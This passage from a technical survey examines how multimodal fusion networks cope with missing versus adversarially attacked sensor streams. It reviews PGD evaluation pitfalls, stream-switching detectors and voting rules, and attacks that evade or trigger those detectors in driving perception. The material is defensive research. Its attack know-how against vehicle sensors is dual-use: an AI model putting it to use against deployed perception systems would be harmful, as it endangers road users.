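The gains with a stream missing and with a stream under attack both need to be compared with the gain on complete inputs. If dropping streams during training adds 20 points when the sound is missing, 5 points when the sound is attacked and 5 points on complete inputs, the network copes much better with missing sound, but the gain under attack may only mean that the network has improved in general.

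The last step uses absence as a reference because a network can always ignore a stream. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?*, work out how well a network can do without a stream $Z$ when it still has a stream $X$. They define the complementary information of $Z$ as

$$\Gamma_Z = I(Z;Y\mid X),$$

which is what $Z$ adds about the answer $Y$ once $X$ is known. If $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains with both streams, the best possible accuracy without $Z$ is at least $e^{-(H+\Gamma_Z)}$. The same floor applies to an attack on $Z$, however large, because a network may answer from $X$ alone.

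If a network scores lower with an attacked stream than without it, switching that stream off would improve its accuracy, provided the attacked stream could be identified. The attack size at which the two accuracies are equal is a useful summary of the test, because above that size the stream does more harm than good.

### When robustness is only apparent

A network can score well under attack because it is robust or because the attack is poor, and the score alone doesn't show which.

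**Weak attacks.** Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked both streams of a UCF101 network with the single-step method FGM at increasing sizes:

| Attack size | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 78.9 | 55.4 | 46.6 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 37.7 | 36.3 |

Tripling the attack's size from 1.0 to 3.0 lowers accuracy by only 2.9 points, even though accuracy is still above the roughly 1% expected from guessing among 101 actions. The curve probably flattens because a single-step attack is limited, not because the network is robust. PGD is a better test, and the tester should keep adding steps and random starting points until accuracy stops falling.

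PGD finds weaknesses by following the gradient, so it can miss them when a processing step has no useful gradient, such as rounding values or assigning each pixel to its nearest lidar point. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used a differentiable version of that nearest-point search in its camera-lidar experiments, so that gradient-based attacks could reach the lidar points.

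Very high confidence can also make a network's gradient useless to an attacker. If the correct class's logit is at least 120 above all the others, every other class has a probability of at most about $10^{-52}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. An attack that reduces the logit lead directly, instead of increasing the loss, avoids this problem.

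**Random dropping during the test.** Modality dropout normally stops after training. If the tester leaves it on, each step of the attack runs on a different random set of streams. With a drop probability of 50%, the attacked stream is missing in about half of the steps, and those steps give no gradient for it. The tester should switch dropping off unless the deployed system also drops streams at random, in which case each step should average the gradient over many random draws.

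Randomly dropping a stream during use can also raise the score under attack without making the network any harder to fool. Suppose a network scores 80% on complete inputs, 60% without sound and 20% with attacked sound. If the system randomly drops the sound half the time, the score under attack rises to 40%, and the score on complete inputs falls to 70%. An attacker who can submit the same recording five times has a 97% chance of getting the altered sound through to the network at least once.

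A few inexpensive checks can expose a failed attack:

- PGD should do at least as much harm as a single step, or as random noise, of the same size. The street-scene attack by Yu and colleagues failed this check.
- An attack computed on the twin should do less harm to the dropout network than one computed on the dropout network itself. If the borrowed attack works better, the dropout network is probably hiding its gradients.
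- An attack of unlimited size should do at least as much harm as replacing the sound with the soundtrack of a different clip, since the attacker could have chosen that soundtrack.
- Once the attack size is large enough to turn a stream into its fill value, accuracy under attack should not exceed accuracy with the stream absent. Removal is then one of the changes open to the attacker.

A network that doesn't use the stream passes all these checks, so the tester still needs the comparison with a network trained without that stream.

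### Sound and video on Kinetics-Sounds

Yang, Wei and colleagues tested the same networks with a stream missing and with one stream under attack, which few studies do. They used Kinetics-Sounds, about 22,000 ten-second YouTube clips of 31 actions that people can both see and hear, such as playing an instrument. Each network encodes the soundtrack and three video frames separately, joins the features and classifies them with a linear layer. The attack is PGD, with a perturbation of total length at most 1.0.

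Joint training is the standard method. Gradient blending adds training tasks for the individual streams, so that neither encoder falls behind the other in training. Adversarial training includes attacked examples in the training data. CRMT is the researchers' margin-based method from the previous section. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Complete | No sound | Sound attacked | No video | Video attacked |
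|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.3 | 23.0 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 61.6 |
| Gradient blending | 70.4 | 43.0 | 15.7 | 48.3 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 63.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 59.1 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 68.2 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 69.8 |

The jointly trained network relies heavily on sound. Without it, accuracy falls to 23.0%, although CRMT reaches 59.1% from the same video. Attacking the sound instead of removing it lowers accuracy to 11.0%.

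Gradient blending helps much more when the sound is absent than when it is attacked, while adversarial training does the opposite. Gradient blending adds 20.0 points when the sound is absent but only 4.7 when it is attacked, slightly less than the 6.1 points it adds on complete inputs. Adversarial training adds 3.2 points for absent sound and 25.9 for attacked sound. Someone who tested the gradient-blending network only with the sound removed would greatly overestimate its resistance to attack.

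Yang, Wei and colleagues tested ten methods. Among the seven that don't include CRMT, the correlation between accuracy without sound and accuracy with attacked sound is about −0.09. Seven networks are too few to establish a rule, but in this group, tolerance of missing sound was almost unrelated to tolerance of attacked sound.

CRMT is the main evidence to the contrary. It raises accuracy by 36.1 points when the sound is absent and by 21.7 points when the sound is attacked, without training on any attacked examples. Higher overall accuracy doesn't explain the gain under attack, because the CRMT network keeps 43% of its complete-input score when the sound is attacked, while the jointly trained network keeps 17%. So a method that makes a network use both streams properly can also make it harder to attack.

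However, it doesn't make the two streams equally hard to attack. The CRMT network loses 16.7 points without sound and 19.8 without video, so by the absence test it depends about equally on both. But it loses 43.1 points when the sound is attacked and 7.6 when the video is attacked. We would expect this from the robustness bound in the previous section if the sound encoder is much more sensitive than the video encoder.

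Unlike modality dropout, CRMT also adjusts the weight of each stream to raise that bound. Modality dropout isn't one of the ten methods. Gradient blending is probably the closest to it in purpose, since both train each stream to work alone, and gradient blending's gain under attack was small.

### Why attacking the video did less harm than removing it

In every network in the table, attacking the video does far less harm than losing it. The jointly trained network drops by 2.7 points when the video is attacked and by 16.3 when it is missing. An attacker with a small budget can't erase the video, so these results don't contradict the argument that wrong data can do more harm than missing data.

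The budget is small. In a picture with 150,000 values on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of Euclidean length 1.0, spread evenly, moves each value by 0.0026, which is less than one step on a 256-step brightness scale. Networks usually rescale pictures first, so the exact figure will differ, but most of the information in the picture survives such a change.

For these networks, an attack on the video must therefore be larger than 1.0 to do more harm than removing the video. For most of them, an attack on the sound becomes worse than removing the sound at a size below 1.0. Attack sizes aren't directly comparable between sound and video, because the two inputs differ in scale and number of values. The video result doesn't show that the networks would withstand a larger attack, so the test needs several sizes.

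A second dataset, Food101, gives the opposite result for pictures. It pairs photographs of dishes with text, and Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked only the photographs. Their jointly trained network scored 82.2% with both streams, 78.3% without the photograph and 72.8% when PGD had altered it. Removing the photograph therefore lowered the score by only 3.9 points, while altering it lowered the score by 9.4. CRMT made little difference, with scores of 77.8% without the photograph and 73.1% under attack.

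This is close to the failure a builder should worry about. The network easily passes the test with photographs missing, but mostly because the text carries nearly all the information. Without the text, accuracy falls to 5.0%.

### A network trained for missing streams, under attack

The closest comparison to a direct test is in the paper's appendix and includes UME-MMA, the method Li, Du and colleagues designed for missing streams. They first train a separate network on each stream, then average the networks' outputs and train them further together. In this second stage, they randomly replace one stream, but never both, with a substitute that carries no information, and they leave some examples complete.

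UME-MMA combines modality dropout with pretraining and averaged outputs. Li, Du and colleagues assume that nobody tells the network when a stream is missing, because a broken sensor may keep sending noise.

The appendix also includes robust multi-task learning (RMTL), which trains on the complete input and on each stream alone. Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked these networks with the same two methods they used to attack both streams at once. CRMT's scores match those from that experiment, so the attack was almost certainly on both streams, with a size of 0.5. The table adds the same paper's results for the earlier methods, in percent.

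| Training | Complete | No video | No sound | FGM on both | PGD on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.3 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 28.8 | 26.8 |
| Gradient blending | 70.4 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 37.1 | 34.4 |
| UME-MMA | 70.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 33.9 | 31.3 |
| RMTL | 66.7 | 50.2 | 29.9 | 36.4 | 34.5 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 48.2 | 26.2 | 51.4 | 50.7 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 49.1 | 46.8 |

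UME-MMA scores 23.7 points higher than the jointly trained network when the sound is missing and 4.5 points higher under PGD attack. It also scores 5.7 points higher on complete inputs, so its advantage under attack is no larger than expected from its higher general accuracy. Under PGD, it keeps 45% of its complete-input score, compared with 42% for the jointly trained network.

Gradient blending is a closer comparison because its accuracy on complete inputs is nearly the same as UME-MMA's and it drops no streams during training. UME-MMA scores 3.7 points higher than gradient blending without sound and 5.0 points higher without video, but 3.2 points lower under either attack. RMTL also does worse than UME-MMA whenever a stream is missing and better under both attacks.

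These results suggest that training with missing streams gives little protection against attack, but they are a harsh test of modality dropout because both streams were attacked. The argument that this training should also protect against attack assumes that one stream stays clean. UME-MMA might do better against an attack on the sound alone, but the appendix doesn't include that test for it.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dropping streams, because UME-MMA differs from joint training in its pretraining and averaging too. Any or all of the three could account for the 4.5-point difference. Training just one more network, built like UME-MMA but without the substitute streams, would show how much of the difference comes from dropping.

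### Results that change with the dataset

Results on one dataset may also not hold on another. In the UCF101 tests, the two streams were colour frames and optical flow (a record of how each part of the picture moves). Gradient blending raised accuracy on complete inputs from 74.2% to 78.4%, but lowered accuracy under PGD on both streams from 43.1% to 20.5%. On VGGSound, a larger set of videos with sound, it raised accuracy under the same attack from 5.6% to 17.4%.

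CRMT's advantage also depends on the dataset. On UCF101 it scored 43.3% under PGD, only 0.2 points above joint training. The evidence that training without attacked examples can greatly improve resistance to attack therefore comes mostly from Kinetics-Sounds.

The training methods rank differently again under random noise. When Yang, Wei and colleagues added Gaussian noise to both streams of Kinetics-Sounds, joint training scored 52.5%, adversarial training 52.4% and gradient blending 46.2%. Gradient blending had improved accuracy without sound and under attack, but it lowered accuracy under noise. Adversarial training had nearly doubled accuracy under PGD, but it didn't improve accuracy under noise. The test has to measure accuracy with a missing stream, under attack and under noise, because none of the three results reliably predicts the others.

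### Camera and lidar under attack

Researchers began studying these questions in driving experiments some years ago. Wang, Wu and colleagues adapted YOLOv4, a detector for single images, to mark vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in camera images with the help of lidar. Their early-fusion version adds two maps made from the lidar points to the image's three colour channels. Their late-fusion version uses a separate encoder for each sensor and then combines the features.

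They attacked one sensor at a time with PGD. They limited how much the attack could change each colour value in the camera image and how far, in metres, it could move each lidar point. Some attacks could change the whole input. Others could change only the parts inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what an attacker could do by painting or modifying a vehicle.

On undamaged data from Waymo, a large set of driving recordings, early fusion scored 36.1 mAP, late fusion 35.0, the camera alone 32.2 and the lidar alone 23.8. The fusion networks also usually withstood an attack on one sensor better than the network that used only that sensor. Early fusion did much better than late fusion when the attack covered the whole picture, and about as well otherwise.

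This supports the idea that a clean second sensor helps. But Wang, Wu and colleagues didn't test the networks with a sensor missing, so their results can't show whether an attacked camera does more harm than no camera. They also tested on just 202 frames, so small differences are unreliable.

Their most useful finding for a tester is that adversarial training on one stream usually made the networks less robust to attacks on the other. Training on attacked pictures weakened them against lidar attacks, and the loss was dramatic when the training attacks covered the whole picture. Training on attacked lidar also weakened them against camera attacks, but less severely. The one clear exception was late fusion trained on lidar attacks inside the car boxes, which lost no robustness to camera attacks.

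Training on attacks against one sensor didn't reliably protect even that sensor. After training on whole-picture attacks, the early-fusion network was less robust to picture attacks than before, except at strengths that defeated every network. Its score on undamaged data fell from 36.1 to 20.0. In one example, the late-fusion network had learned to draw very large boxes, which contained the car but no longer showed where the car ended.

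Training on attacks against both sensors reduced these problems but brought only a small improvement, and not in every test. This fits the previous section's objection to Kim and Ghosh's argument for training against joint attacks.

The training method may account for some of the failure. Wang, Wu and colleagues generated the training attacks with a fast single-step method but tested with PGD, so stronger attacks during training might have worked better. The side effects do not always occur. On Kinetics-Sounds, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack on either the sound or the video. A builder should therefore retest every stream under attack after adding any defence, including streams the defence was not meant to protect.

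The experiment provides no direct evidence about modality dropout, because Wang, Wu and colleagues didn't compare YOLO or AVOD networks trained with and without it. For the YOLO networks, the training details list only one augmentation method, Mosaic, which pastes several pictures together. The team trained AVOD, the detector that Kim and Ghosh used, according to its original instructions.

The way a network represents a stream can affect how easy that stream is to attack. AVOD's lidar side was especially easy to attack, possibly because AVOD turns the lidar points into a bird's-eye-view map that preserves each small displacement. The YOLO networks turn the points into a depth picture, which smooths away some of the changes. Dropping whole sensors in training wouldn't alter either conversion.

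### Camera and radar in 2026

The study by Zhou and colleagues covers five camera-radar networks, two that detect objects (CRN and RADIANT) and three that estimate distances. It tests the networks against damage, not against attacks tailored to them.

The scores support that reading. Zhou and colleagues blurred the front camera's pictures in six ways. At the strongest settings, CRN fell from 47.3 mAP to between 35.3 and 35.8, and RADIANT fell from 36.3 to about 27. If strong blur simply made that camera useless, every kind of blur should lower a network's score to about the same level, which is what happened. An attack fitted to the network could lower the score further, because it could make the front camera's pictures misleading as well as useless.

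The radar results show even more clearly that the false data was not optimised to cause damage. Adding 10% false radar points slightly improved both detectors, from 57.5 to 58.2 mAP for CRN and from 38.0 to 38.6 for RADIANT, and a competent attacker would not choose a change that helps the network. With 50% false points, CRN fell to 53.7.

Radar faults also did little harm to the networks that estimate distances. For Cam&mmWave, the strongest Gaussian blur of the camera image raised the average error from 2.04 to 10.53, while radar distances that were wrong by 200% raised it only to 2.31. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' reliance on the camera. The networks filter radar readings, give uncertain ones less weight and often discard those that don't match an object in the picture. Radar is harder to exploit in these designs largely because it has less influence, which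 makes the camera the obvious sensor to attack.

Another problem with comparing the sensors is that CRN's camera and radar results probably come from different networks, while the test described above requires the same network for both. CRN's undamaged score in the radar experiments, 57.5 mAP with an average position error of 0.416, exactly matches the published test result of its largest version. Its undamaged score in the camera experiments, 47.3 mAP, is much closer to the 49.0 of a smaller version.

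CRN is also the only one of the five documented as having been trained with some input data dropped. In *CRN*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) randomly removed radar points and whole radar sweeps, which are the separate scans that the network collects over time. This is closer to dropping scattered values than to dropping the sensor, because some radar data normally remains.

For their own sensor-failure test, Kim, Shin and colleagues used additional training, which they describe only as data augmentation taken from the detector *AutoAlignV2* (2022). *AutoAlignV2* introduced two training techniques, pasting extra objects into the scene and dropping camera images. Kim, Shin and colleagues say they didn't paste in objects, so they probably dropped images. It isn't clear whether the versions Zhou and colleagues tested had this training. Zhou and colleagues mention modality dropout only as a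 possible part of future training.

Even with the additional training, CRN depended heavily on its cameras. Its average precision for cars was 68.8 with both sensors, 43.8 without radar and 12.8 without cameras. By the fair test from the first section, it scored 5.6 points lower than a camera-only network when the radar failed and 17.8 points lower than a radar-only network when the cameras failed.

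The radar results fit the pattern from the gesture experiments, in which networks learned to handle mostly the faults they were trained on. CRN was trained with scattered radar points missing, and deleting 70% of the radar points lowered its mAP by only 1.6 points in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Losing the radar completely lowered average precision for cars by 25 points in tests by Kim, Shin and colleagues. The two tests used different measures and different versions of CRN, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

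A researcher could train CRN with and without dropped camera images, then run PGD on the camera inputs of both versions to see whether the dropping protects against attack. Testing the same two networks with missing and blurred images would show whether tolerance to absence, blur and attack rises together.

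## Switching off a suspect stream

A network trained with modality dropout still works after the software removes a stream. This helps against an attacker, because altering a removed stream has no effect. But the system still needs a separate way to choose which stream to remove and when, because an attacked stream keeps delivering data that looks normal.

### What a correct decision is worth

Yang and colleagues measured this on two datasets with three streams each. On KITTI, their network finds road users from a camera image, a depth map made from lidar points and a second depth map estimated from a pair of cameras. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of 39,596 first-person video clips, it identifies the action from images, motion and sound.

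An attack on the camera image lowered standard fusion's average precision for cars from 93.5 to 14.3. A network that used only the two depth maps scored 90.4, so removing the camera image gained 76 points under attack and would have lost about 3 without one. On EPIC-Kitchens, an attack on the pictures lowered accuracy from 30.2% to 0.0%, while a network without pictures scored 21.9%. Removing the pictures therefore gained 21.9 points under attack and would have lost 8.3 without one.

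Yang and colleagues trained each of these two-stream networks separately, for a single combination of streams. A dropout-trained network has to handle every combination with the same weights, so it may do worse. The gap was only 2.3 points for CMT without lidar, but 17.8 for CRN without cameras.

### A detector that compares the streams

Yang and colleagues then replaced the perfect decision with a learned one. A small network, which they call the odd-one-out network, compares the features of the three streams and produces four probabilities: one for an attack on each stream and one for no attack. The fusion layer contains four small networks, three that each leave out one stream and one that uses them all. It adds up their outputs, weighted by the matching probabilities:

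$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{3} o_i\, e_i(z_{-i}) + o_4\, e_4(z_1,z_2,z_3).$$

Here $z_i$ are the features of stream $i$, $o_i$ are the detector's probabilities and $e_i$ are the four fusion networks. Training uses clean and attacked inputs and leaves the encoders unchanged. The table gives the detector's accuracy and the resulting scores, all in percent. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Task | Attacked stream | Detector correct | Standard fusion | Fusion with detector | Attacked stream excluded |
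|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | None | 96.2 | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| | Camera image | 93.5 | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | Lidar depth | 98.2 | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 98.0 | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, actions | None | 66.8 | 30.2 | 31.4 | – |
| | Pictures | 73.4 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| | Motion | 88.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| | Sound | 84.7 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |

The detector achieved 93% of the gain from a perfect decision under the camera attack on KITTI, and 77% under the picture attack on EPIC-Kitchens. When a random detector replaced it, the score for cars under the camera attack was 17.9, and accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens was zero under every attack. Three of the four fusion networks use the attacked stream, so the attack gets through unless nearly all the weight goes to the fourth. Reducing a suspect stream's influence without removing it may therefore help very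 little.

The detector mattered less in a third task, which was to judge from text, sound and video whether a film review is positive. When the sound was attacked, accuracy was 74.5% with a random detector and 73.2% with the trained one, so most of the protection against that attack must have come from retraining the fusion layers.

Retraining the fusion layers on attacked streams was not enough to protect the networks on the other two datasets. Yang and colleagues tried it with a version of Kim and Ghosh's latent ensemble layer and with gated fusion, which multiplies each stream's features by learned weights. Under the camera attack, gated fusion scored 57.2 for cars. The latent ensemble scored 4.0, lower than the standard network that had never trained on attacks, and its score on clean inputs also fell to 71.4. On EPIC-Kitchens, the two methods scored between 6.2% and 14.3% across the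 three attacks.

The detector's advantage shrank when the attacker didn't know how the network fused its streams. Yang and colleagues computed attacks on single-stream networks and used them against the fusion networks. When these attacks altered the pictures, gated fusion reached 22.7% on EPIC-Kitchens and the detector version 24.5%. Both beat the two-stream network without pictures, because a weak attack leaves useful information in the stream and removal discards it. Yang and colleagues call the two-stream score an upper bound, but it is a reference point that a good network can exceed.

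### Why repeated information helps

On KITTI, separate networks that each used one stream scored between 87.0 and 92.9 for cars, close to the 93.5 from all three streams. On EPIC-Kitchens, single-stream networks scored 18.7% from pictures, 19.0% from motion and 12.1% from sound, against 30.2% from all three. The KITTI streams carry largely the same information, while each EPIC-Kitchens stream adds information that the others lack.

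The detector works better when streams repeat information, because it can only find a conflict about something that at least two streams show. If both depth maps show a car and the camera features don't, the detector can see that the camera disagrees with the other two. But if the pictures wrongly suggest a carrot instead of an onion, the sound of chopping may fit either, so the detector may find no conflict. Repetition also means that removing a stream does less harm, since the remaining streams still contain most of the information needed for the answer.

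The detector worked better on the encoders' features than on the streams' separate predictions. It identified attacks on the EPIC-Kitchens pictures 73.4% of the time with the features, but only 54.7% of the time when Yang and colleagues gave it differences between single-stream predictions instead. Two streams can legitimately disagree, and the features contain more of the context needed to recognize when they do.

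The KITTI results probably overstate the protection a real car would get. The stereo depth map comes from camera images, but the attack changed only the finished camera stream and left the depth map clean. A misleading pattern on a vehicle could disturb both at once, leaving two of the three streams wrong.

### Counting votes

A simpler way to decide is to have the network make one prediction from each stream and take a majority vote. If an attacker alters stream A and leaves B and C clean, two of the three predictions come from clean streams, and whenever those two agree, they determine the result.

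Leaving out one stream at a time instead usually makes each prediction more accurate, because it uses two streams. However, an attacker who controls A can then win the vote by two to one, because only the prediction from B and C excludes A.

With $k$ streams and a vote from every group of $s$ streams, the share of clean votes is

$$\frac{k-s}{k}.$$

The clean votes form a majority only if each vote uses fewer than half of the streams ($s < k/2$). With three streams, each vote must use a single stream. With five, pairs also work, since six of the ten pairs exclude the attacked stream. With two streams, the clean stream and the attacked one get one vote each, so there is no majority. If they disagree, something is wrong, but the votes can't be used to tell which stream to remove. Zhou and colleagues raise the same problem for camera and radar.

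Each network's vote has to be counted rather than averaged with the others. When Yang and colleagues averaged the scores of three single-stream networks and attacked the pictures, the correct verb ranked first in only 0.3% of clips, although the clean streams kept it in the top five in 58.1%.

Majority voting loses accuracy when each stream carries only part of the information needed. If an attack on the EPIC-Kitchens pictures makes the picture stream's vote wrong, the majority is correct only when motion and sound are both right. This can happen in at most 12.1% of clips, the accuracy of sound alone, whereas the detector reached 16.8%.

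*PatchCleanser* (2021), a defence against attacks confined to a small patch of an image, has a rule for finding a lone clean vote. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes it as the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per image. Applied to streams, the rule would work like this:

1. Leave out each stream in turn. If all the predictions agree, accept them.
2. If they disagree, take each minority prediction and leave out one more stream at a time. Accept the minority prediction if it never changes.
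3. If no minority prediction passes, accept the majority.

In the example, the prediction from B and C is in the minority. The network compares it with the predictions from B alone and C alone, and accepts it if both match it. A wrong minority prediction from A and C would fail this check, because C alone gives the clean prediction.

The rule guarantees that no change to a single stream can alter the final answer, provided the network classifies the clean input correctly after every removal of one or two streams. With three streams, the network must therefore classify the input correctly from each stream alone, so the guarantee covers no more inputs than a simple vote among single streams. The rule's advantage over that vote is that it uses pairs of streams to classify ordinary inputs. With only two streams, the condition can't be checked because removing both leaves no input.

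This defence also combines a training method with a separate decision rule. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), PatchCleanser fine-tunes its classifier on images with parts masked out. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) goes further by masking every training image. Modality dropout could similarly prepare a fusion network for the rule. However, the published guarantees for patches don't show how often the rule's condition would hold when whole streams are masked.

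### The cost of false alarms

Most inputs are clean, so even a small false-alarm rate can cost more than the detector saves. Let $q$ be the share of inputs under attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If removing the stream gains $V$ points under attack and costs $C$ points otherwise, switching is worthwhile when

$$q\,d\,V > (1-q)\,f\,C.$$

For KITTI, with $V=76.1$, $C=3.1$, $d=0.935$ and $f=0.038$, switching does more good than harm once about one input in 600 is under attack. For EPIC-Kitchens, with $V=21.9$, $C=8.3$, $d=0.734$ and $f=0.332$, the threshold is about one in seven. These figures are rough because average precision isn't a simple average over inputs. They are also based on the assumptions that the switch removes the stream completely and that every false alarm switches off the pictures, the stream whose loss does the most damage.

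Yang and colleagues' network avoids much of this loss of accuracy by mixing its fusion networks instead of choosing one. Its clean accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens rose from 30.2% to 31.4% despite false alarms on a third of the clips. Accuracy also rose slightly for the two methods without a detector, so the extra training probably helped. On KITTI, the network's clean score for cars fell by 2.9 points, but when training was equal the difference was 1.5 points, which was smaller than the variation between the three parts of the validation data used in that comparison.

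A builder can measure $f$ on ordinary recordings but usually can't measure $d$ or $q$ as accurately. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that missed detections are harder to estimate because representative attack data are scarce.

An average score can also hide the harm of a single false alarm. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirror attacks on lidar, considers a check that rejects any lidar object the camera doesn't confirm. In low light, the camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects clearly, and the check would reject it.

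A separate diagnosis after the alarm can reduce such errors. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents DeLorean, which identifies which of a robotic vehicle's sensors are under attack. It identified attacked sensors 96% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5%, and cut needless responses to false alarms by a factor of four. DeLorean then estimates the missing values from data recorded before the attack. Such data could also help decide which of two conflicting streams to trust, although a vehicle's position and speed are much easier to predict than the contents of a street.

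### Recent switches, mostly tested on failures

In 2025 and 2026, researchers built several object detectors for driving that change which sensor they rely on. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes one with a router much like SARFusion's. For each possible object, the router picks a decoder that uses lidar, cameras or both.

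Park and colleagues first trained the decoders on complete inputs. They then froze the decoders and trained the router, dropping the lidar in a third of the examples and the cameras in another third. In those examples, the router was trained to choose the decoder that doesn't need the missing sensor. Their detector scored 4.2 mAP points higher than CMT when the lidar was missing and 1.9 points higher when the cameras were missing. It also gained 6.7 points when the lidar covered only a 120-degree view, a fault it hadn't been trained on.

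The network in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* mixes two versions of the camera features, one that uses lidar to judge distance and one that doesn't. Its router sets the mixture from the average and maximum of the lidar features. With no lidar data, the network scored up to 34.7 mAP, while the detectors it builds on scored zero. But the mixing weight doesn't limit the lidar's influence, because the raw lidar features also enter the next layer.

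Both studies tested sensor failures and simulated weather, not attacks. Their routers learned to recognize missing sensors, but an attacked lidar stream can have normal averages and maxima, so there is little reason to expect either router to reject it.

A stream's own confidence is also a poor guide to whether it has failed. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested this on three systems, one of which combines text with tabular data. When the text failed in that system, plain fusion had an error rate of 45.0%. Weighting the streams by confidence gave the same rate, because the failed stream stayed confident. A gate based on estimated competence lowered the rate to 30.9%, close to the 29.4% from the best single stream. However, the gate raised the error rate on clean data from 22.7% to 25.4%, and in another system it didn't help when the text failed.

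Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, tested switching under attack in a driving simulator. Their method updates its trust in each source over time and gives trusted sources more weight. However, the sources are separate agents in a network, such as those in a smart city, so the method has more independent views to draw on than one car has.

### Attacks on the switch

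The detector is another network, so an attacker can target it too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered inputs and bypassed them all. Yang and colleagues accounted for this risk by computing their main attacks on the whole network, including the detector. But they used only ten PGD steps, so a longer search might find attacks that their detector misses.

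*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) explains why strong claims about detectors deserve suspicion. Suppose a detector accepts every clean input and, for any change of size up to $\epsilon$, either raises an alarm or lets through a correct answer. It could then be used to classify any input changed by at most $\epsilon/2$, by searching everything within $\epsilon/2$ of that input for one the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because the clean original is in that range. Any input it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so its label is correct.

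The detector therefore yields a robust classifier, but one far too slow to use. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The result is less discouraging for fusion networks with redundant streams, because a classifier there could plausibly be robust by answering from the clean streams.

An attacker may also want to trigger the alarm. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a design in which an alarm immediately transfers control to a trusted fallback module. If the fallback is a weaker sensor, the attacker can degrade the system just by making the better sensor look suspicious. If CMT were forced to switch off its lidar, its mAP would fall by nearly half with masked-modal training and to zero without it, so dropout training limits the damage from this attack even though it can't prevent the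 alarm.

Switching off the wrong stream is worse, because it removes clean evidence and gives the attacked stream more influence. A network with only a camera and a lidar would then be working entirely from the attacker's data.

Comparing streams also fails if the attacker alters them so that they agree. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated a false object at matching places in the camera image and lidar data. The attack succeeded against a perception model in 85.5% of attempts across 400 KITTI scenes. If those were the only two sensors, a vote or consistency check would have found no disagreement that justified rejecting the object.

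*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malicious software inside a lidar, therefore treats cross-sensor checks as a secondary defence. It recommends first protecting the sensor with signed firmware and secure start-up, then verifying that it is running approved code.

A builder who adds a switch should test it against three attacks: one that keeps the altered stream on, one that makes the switch remove a clean stream, and one that forces the car onto its weakest sensor. The builder should report the lowest of the three scores.
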